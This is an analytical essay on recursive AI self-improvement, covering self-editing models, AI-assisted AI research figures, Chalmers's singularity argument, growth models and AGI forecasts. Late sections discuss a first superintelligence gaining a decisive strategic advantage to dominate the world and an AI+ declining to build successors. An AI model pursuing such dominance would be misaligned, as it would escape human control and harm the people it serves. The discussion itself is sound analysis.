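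The researchers tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage that was no longer in its context window. The model answered 33.5% correctly after training directly on the passage and 47.0% after training on SEAL's self-edits, which also worked better than training data written by GPT-4.1. This method changes the model's weights and is a step towards the continual learning that present systems lack, but the model controls only a small part of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, although in both that study and SEAL it only supplies data and settings to a fixed training procedure.

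SEAL also bears on the objection that a neural network can't redesign itself because it can't read its own weights. A language model can't look up a particular weight or say what it does. Sotala thinks a mind would have to understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes make sense, and suggests that developers could build an AGI to be easy to understand. Nobody built today's language models that way. An AI given its weights as a file would see the same billions of unexplained numbers that its engineers see.

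The objection counts against the idea of an AI that inspects its own mind and corrects the flaws one by one, but an AI can still improve itself by training and testing, as SEAL does. Human engineers can't read the weights either, and they have made language models much better by the same means, so opacity doesn't put the machine at a disadvantage to them. It does make both depend on good tests, and Sotala warns that some modifications could cause long-term problems that only appear after extended testing.

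The computing needed for training is a more serious obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that agents could rewrite their own training programs and produce a new underlying model, but leaves this for future work because it takes so much computing. Suppose people need three months to design a large model and three more to train it. An AI that did the design work in a day would cut the cycle from six months to a little over three, which is less than twice as fast, however good the design. To go faster still, it would have to find a way to train with less computing, or improve an existing model with small updates.

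### Improving the training process and the chips

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, has made training language models slightly cheaper. A person gives it a program and an automatic way to score the program's results. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes to the code, and the system keeps the most promising versions and builds on them. The Darwin Gödel Machine works in a similar way but rewrites its own code, while AlphaEvolve improves other programs.

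Some of those programs help to make Gemini. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a design for one of Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit, and the chip's designers checked that it still worked correctly.

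Gemini thus contributed to its own successors at the two deepest levels in the table. The savings are small, since 1% of a 100-day training run is one day, but Google is so large that 0.7% of its computing is worth a great deal of money. AlphaEvolve needs a score that a computer can calculate automatically, so it is much better suited to speeding up a calculation than to choosing a new architecture, which may take months of training to evaluate.

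### How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies now use AI at almost every stage of building the next model. Their reports, in which most of the figures are their own, are the best evidence on whether machines can improve AI faster than engineers can.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

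More code also means more to check. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

Claude has improved fastest at tasks with a clear target. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models with each other is fairer because they all started with the same code, and it suggests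 that Claude went from slightly below a skilled person to far above one in less than a year.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of running time, ten times the researchers' total if each worked 40 hours. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

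Choosing a research direction is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Fairly ordinary advice could win these comparisons because the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. This fits the company's view that people are still better at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end.

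Anthropic replies that such judgment may not be decisive. It argues that great ideas such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned good research judgment, Anthropic says, each person could direct far more work than before. The claim about the quantity of work seems right, but a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments must still decide which deserve the largest training runs, and computing power for those is scarce.

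Two announcements from September 2026 went further. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The company used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The name seems generous given OpenAI's October success rates, which show that its agents failed at most tasks that would take a person even half a day, though an intern can still be useful without finishing most tasks unaided.

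Other evidence from 2026 is less impressive. Anthropic's system card from the same September, which reports a new model's tests and risks, found no sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tackled questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can write and run everything a study needs and still produce research that experts in the subject won't accept.

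Individual output can rise fourfold while progress rises much less. If a third of a project's time goes to waiting for training runs and reviews, doing everything else four times as fast makes the project only twice as fast. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October fits that calculation. The estimate may also be consistent with the system card, because a company could reach a doubling in one month without having sustained it for several.

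These figures compare engineers who have AI with engineers who don't. To redesign itself faster than engineers can improve it, a machine would have to make faster progress alone than the engineers make with its help. None of the companies has reported an AI doing this for a whole model.

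## The argument from human level to far beyond it

Chalmers asked what would follow if AI systems became better than people at designing AI. He split Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The premises use three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

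1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is slower than many advocates of the idea expect. Each step also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

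For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In a later reply to his critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, and anyone who asks how often it evolves must live on one of them, so our existence is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

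### From human level to above the best human

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't produce geniuses by improving how they conceive. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible, because engineers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Chalmers thinks that if the first AI were an emulation, researchers could experiment on it to find an extendible method.

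This argument is weaker than it looks, because his definitions put AI at the level of an average person and AI+ above everyone. Improving a method that produces average intelligence might produce intelligence only slightly above average, far below Einstein's. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from the level of a club player in the 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. That is still "within decades", so it is consistent with his premise, but it doesn't support the idea that the step would take days. A system with uneven abilities might take the step faster, because it would already surpass people in some areas and have less left to improve.

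### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning supports the third premise. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and whoever created it. The premise holds if each system can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, and if enough such steps add up to superintelligence. The proportionality thesis guarantees each further step by assuming that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis needs to hold only for some kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

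If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold over 49 generations. But returns could diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
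| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

In the right-hand column, every system designs a better one, yet intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Recursive self-improvement therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied that δ is the minimum gain in the argument, so the gains can't shrink below it. His reply is logically correct, but it doesn't show whether real systems could keep making gains of that size.

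His short argument for the thesis is that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer, so the example is about design ability, not intelligence. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they don't show that it is false.

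Chalmers said that one of the most interesting responses he had come across was a parody of this argument from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we could train a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and partly because pupils' brains have a limited capacity. AI designers can avoid the second problem by building a larger network, but they may still face the first.

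Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. A chess program that gains 100 rating points every year makes constant progress on the rating scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by the same factor each year. We can avoid much of this difficulty by asking how fast AI research would go.

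### What each machine advantage contributes

| Advantage | What it adds to AI research | Where it enters the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | More results and code available at once | May raise ability, which helps with the step to AI+ |
| Speed | Shorter design cycles | Supports "soon after" |
| No sleep | More working hours | Supports "soon after" |
| Copying | More researchers | Supports "soon after" |
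| Self-modification, or designing a successor | A better designer for the next round | Supports the repeated steps from AI+ to AI++ |

Speed, copying and freedom from sleep raise output, but none of them makes the system more intelligent in the sense the argument uses. Each also gives only a one-time gain. A company that copies one AI researcher to get a thousand will still have a thousand of the same ability next year unless someone buys more processors or improves the software. Only redesigning the system changes how well it can do the next redesign.

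A machine's output alone might still be a reason to worry. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks the gap between that being and us would be at least as large as the gap between people and dogs, even if it were no cleverer than those geniuses. But a group of the same size would have to think about 160 million times as fast as people do, whereas agents today are several times as fast on whole tasks. The Manhattan Project also had to build enormous factories, and faster thinking could not have built them in a second.

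### The speed explosion

One kind of redesign increases speed without increasing intelligence. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose human-level AIs design processors, and it takes them two years to design one that is twice as fast. They then move to the new processors and do the next two years' worth of design in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

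2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Within four years there would be infinitely many generations, and speed would pass any finite limit. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent, intelligence would pass any finite limit too. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out, but he thinks both speed and intelligence might come close to the physical limits, which are probably far above what the human brain can do.

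The calculation also leaves out manufacturing. On this schedule the tenth design cycle lasts about a day and a half, which is too short to make a batch of chips, let alone build a chip factory. If each generation needs six months of manufacturing however fast its designers think, the cycles last 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, and never less than six months. Ten generations still produce a machine roughly a thousand times as fast, but they take about nine years instead of four, and progress settles into a steady doubling every six months instead of accelerating into an explosion.

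### A model in which AI does the research

Software is a more promising route, because a company can install a better program without building a factory. Economists analyse this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs. If developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing, *A* has doubled. Let *L* be the amount of research effort. Then:

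growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the rate of progress by 29% for the same effort.

As long as people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it, and that software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

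growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 42 months |

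In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. In the first row, ideas get harder to find with every doubling, but research effort grows fast enough to more than compensate. If the exponents never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, but they would have to change eventually because software can't become infinitely efficient.

This bears on Thorstad's objection that good ideas become harder to find, which is a well-documented pattern. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years only by spending vastly more. Thorstad argues that the pattern comes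 from the problems, not the people working on them, so using AI systems as researchers wouldn't remove it.

That is probably true, but it shows only that β is greater than zero. On the chip figures, research effort had to grow eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14% per doubling. If each doubling had supplied more than 14% extra research effort, chip progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity. It didn't, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't enable it to replace a chip designer. AI software can increasingly do an AI researcher's work, so whether its progress accelerates depends on how much extra research effort each improvement supplies.

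### Estimates of the feedback loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question with data. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

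It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier. If software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows steadily, the extra effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty. It follows that:

λ/β = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort

Staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort has tripled each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that software efficiency also triples each year. On a logarithmic scale, both growth rates are ln 3, or about 1.1, so their ratio is 1, which is the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down.

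The model above assumed that software twice as good supplies twice the research effort. To test this, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. When developers double training compute, the resulting AI model typically scores about 4.5 points higher, and the economists assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With a ratio of 1, progress accelerates only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

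The economists estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. They combine the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll with the 16-point difference in score between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appear to be getting stronger.

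This is only as reliable as its inputs, and published estimates of software progress differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, counting only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Whitfill and colleagues estimate annual growth at 3.5-fold across all stages of development, and Ho's 2026 estimate is tenfold. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give the following ratios and thresholds.

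| Yearly growth in software efficiency | λ/β | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But that figure is probably too high, because it relies on that poll. In METR's survey, technical workers reported only 1.4- to twofold gains. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table. Naam also found that agents manage much shorter tasks inside companies than METR's tests suggest, which is another reason to doubt that a higher benchmark score brings a matching increase in useful research.

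An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also report that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. A company wouldn't make that change unless it thought the models were useful. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but we can't safely assume it will stay true for the next two years.

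### Whether scarce computing power blocks the process

An AI that does research needs computing power to run experiments as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went on experiments and on training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI supplied a hundred times as many researchers and the number of processors stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait for computing time.

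How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of labour times computing:

effort = √(labour × computing)

With computing fixed, a hundred times as much labour produces only ten times as much effort. The growth rate of *A* then depends on λ/2 − β, so progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 2. A ratio of 1 would be far too low. Extra labour would eventually add nothing if every experiment needed a fixed amount of computing that thought could not replace, but the shortage of computing would hardly matter if careful thought could replace most experiments.

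Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing as relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. Better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more experiments. This helps only if small experiments are informative. If researchers must test every idea at nearly full scale, and full scale keeps growing, this gain disappears. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing to find out. They admit that this would be expensive, and that it would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the processors.

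A second shortage could be of computing for training. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that many software improvements help mainly in very large models. As an extreme case, the economists consider a model in which ability equals *T* × *A*, where *T* is the amount of training computing and *A* is the quality of the software, but stops rising once *A* reaches *T*. If *T* is 100, ability levels off at 10,000 however good the software becomes. The economists also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same data, which is that researchers may have found improvements for large models because companies were building large models. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

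In practice, the supply of computing can grow. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more processors, and this economic loop could add to the acceleration. It is slower than software loops because it requires building data centres. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Even without a shortage, AI might speed up only part of the work. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to several researchers' observation that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. If a program already uses its processors at 50% of their capacity, the best possible rewrite can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the parts of the work that AI can't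 improve, as in Amdahl's law. Thorstad argues that a single such bottleneck would be enough to slow an intelligence explosion. That is a strong objection to an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but a growth spurt that made AI research ten times as productive before it stalled could still take AI from human level to well above it.

An acceleration might also be narrow, confined to work such as programming and mathematics. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. Software efficiency would then accelerate, but economic growth might not. The economists think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a better way to learn and so improve at everything else.

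### Objections to the idea of an explosion

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis requires extraordinary evidence, because it claims that very fast growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He notes that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

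This is a good reason not to extrapolate a curve to infinity, but a weaker reason to expect growth to stop near human level. World population more than doubled between 1900 and 1975 before its growth slowed. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is strong against the claim that machines will surpass us as far as we surpass mice, but much weaker against the claim that they will surpass the best human scientists.

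He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. But the comparison depends heavily on the scale used, since linear gains in chess ratings mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Most of the examples also involve people adding computing power, whereas the argument for an intelligence explosion is mainly about better designs.

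François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in a 2017 essay that no mind improves itself in isolation. He said that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that most people with exceptionally high IQs don't make exceptional discoveries. It took a whole civilisation to develop computers, and science, which already improves its own tools, needs exponentially more resources to keep up roughly linear progress. One answer is that an AI needn't work in isolation, since a company could run thousands of copies with access to everything people have written and the ability to order experiments. Chollet's point about science is harder to answer. It amounts to claiming that β is large, and the available data put the ratio of λ to β too close to 1 to settle whether he is right.

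Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, raised a more abstract objection from the theory of computation. He argued that ordinary computers can never create machines that belong to a more powerful mathematical class, so they can never reach AI++. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein could all belong to the same class and still differ enormously in intelligence, so that class could include superintelligence too. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to the same place. Chalmers answered that IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade, so 300 years would add about 90 points. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone today, but the gain would be far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a human.

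### Defeaters and decisive advantages

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought something would probably stop the process first. He argued that if superintelligent beings are likely to exist, they have probably run many simulations of worlds like ours, so we are probably in one. Our creators would then have a reason to destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like a scientist's calculations left running overnight, and would pose little danger to whoever ran them. Prinz also mentioned disease, environmental destruction and weapons. Chalmers accepted these because his conclusion already makes an exception for disasters.

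Setting all such possibilities aside as defeaters makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle. People might choose not to build AI+, or AI+ might decline to create its successors. He adds that a single AI+ could overcome this obstacle if it greatly valued building better AI and came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

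Bostrom also claims in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. The philosopher John Danaher, in his 2014 analysis of the book, treated this as a separate premise in Bostrom's argument for catastrophe. It needs to be separate because a superintelligent system could still have equally capable rivals.

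Whether a small lead becomes decisive depends on whether progress accelerates. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both double their systems' ability every six months. The leader's systems are always twice as able. If both companies instead follow the four-year speed explosion, then after three and a half years the leader has finished three doublings and the rival two, so the gap is still twofold. Less than six months later, the leader has finished six doublings and the rival still two, so the gap is sixteenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

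The example assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, but the rival could hire the leader's staff, copy its published ideas or steal its weights, and governments could intervene. The leader would also need time to turn a sixteenfold lead in software into a similar lead in factories, soldiers or money. If progress came in spurts instead, the leader would slow down at each bottleneck, giving its rivals a chance to catch up.

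## What forecasters mean when they date AGI

Published forecasts of when AI will reach human level range from "it already has" to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and they also use "AGI" for different events, some of which include a machine advantage as well as human-level ability. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence.

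### What has to happen

The most widely quoted dates come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 and includes AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues set out the two definitions the surveys use in place of AGI. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour applies the same standard to every occupation. Respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

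Both definitions go beyond human level, since they require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. Low cost is a machine advantage because it depends largely on what a company pays to run more copies for more hours.

The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares AI with a more skilled human than HLMI does, and allows it to cost more. A commercially available system has to "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. If a lawyer costs $200 an hour, a system that does better legal work for $900 an hour meets the institute's cost condition but not HLMI's. But HLMI also covers physical work such as plumbing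 and surgery, which the institute leaves out. A footnote to the same article describes AGI differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much narrower event. Its "automated coder" is an AI that could do all the coding for a company's AI project, replacing the whole coding staff. Such a system might be bad at choosing which experiments to run, or at work outside AI. The group's earlier milestone, the "superhuman coder", required machine advantages in speed and number as well as the ability of the best human engineer. A company had to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it had research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

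On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, two questions about AGI each list tests that a single system must pass. To count as "weakly general", the system has to pass as human in a text conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old Atari game from a limited amount of play. The harder question requires a two-hour conversation that includes images and sound, high marks on academic and programming tests, and enough skill with a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Neither list limits the system's cost or requires it to hold a job, so a system could pass the first set of tests years before anyone could use it to replace an office worker.

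Some forecasters use simpler definitions. Astral Codex Ten's essay *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. A "wide range" is much less than every task, and 22.3% of the researchers said such a system already exists.

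The same month, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he expects AGI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had said five to ten years in December 2025, and around 2030 or possibly sooner in May. He has used "AGI" to mean a system with all human cognitive capabilities. He also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology seriously, which is a reason for some caution about the date.

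The table's central date is the year with a 50% chance in some rows and the middle respondent's expected date in others. The first two rows come from the latest AI Impacts survey, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises. The Epoch AI row comes from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which describes a group of forecasters who answered a question about HLMI with the same wording.

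| Source | What has to exist | Central date | When and who | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on HLMI | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 | December 2024; published AI researchers, 1,580 in the whole survey | No major disruption to science, if the 2023 wording still applied |
| Portfolio, on full automation of labour | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 | Same survey | None in the 2023 wording |
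| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI above the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 2050 | April–May 2026; a panel of AI experts | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Same | 2047 | Same survey; people with outstanding forecasting records | Same |
| Epoch AI | HLMI | 2030 | People who forecast AI progress in 2025, mostly with a few years' experience in AI | None stated |
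| *My AI Opinions* | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | One commentator | Ability, not actual use |
| Playtech | AI as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | October 2026; 103 researchers | None stated |
| Tom's Guide, on Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive capability | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026; one person | None stated |

Definitions can't explain all the differences. Hassabis's threshold requires at least as much ability as the institute's, which should push his date later, yet his date is about twenty years earlier than the experts' median. His lack of a price limit could account for a few of those years at most. The rest looks like real disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

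Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The forecasters Epoch AI describes gave a date of 2030 in answer to a question for which AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042. Nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's group reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and many were unusually worried about catastrophe. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues. Only 10% responded in 2024, and researchers at the top companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less there.

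The experts' 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they did, the median estimates were a 50% chance of agreement by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These overall figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

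Forecasting what a panel will agree on is an unusual task, and the results can be misreported. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the organising institute corrected a figure it had presented as an ordinary probability. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, which is not the same as a 23% chance of the scenario. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would say so, the chance of a majority doing so would be zero.

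The panel may also be too cautious about the near future. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI could complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, as measured by METR. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because METR's software tasks are far from covering every non-physical occupation.

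### How two similar questions came out decades apart

AI Impacts has found a large gap between its two definitions in all four of its surveys.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (full automation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

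In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say that the gap would seem to be an effect of wording if both terms refer to the same event, but that they don't know what causes it. AI Impacts still had no clear explanation for the 56-year gap in the latest survey.

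The examples that people saw first are a likely cause. Researchers who were asked about full automation first predicted when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Those who were asked about HLMI first considered a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Researchers expected most of the tasks on that list to be feasible within ten years. After thinking about tasks like these, people may imagine "every task" as a long list of similar chores.

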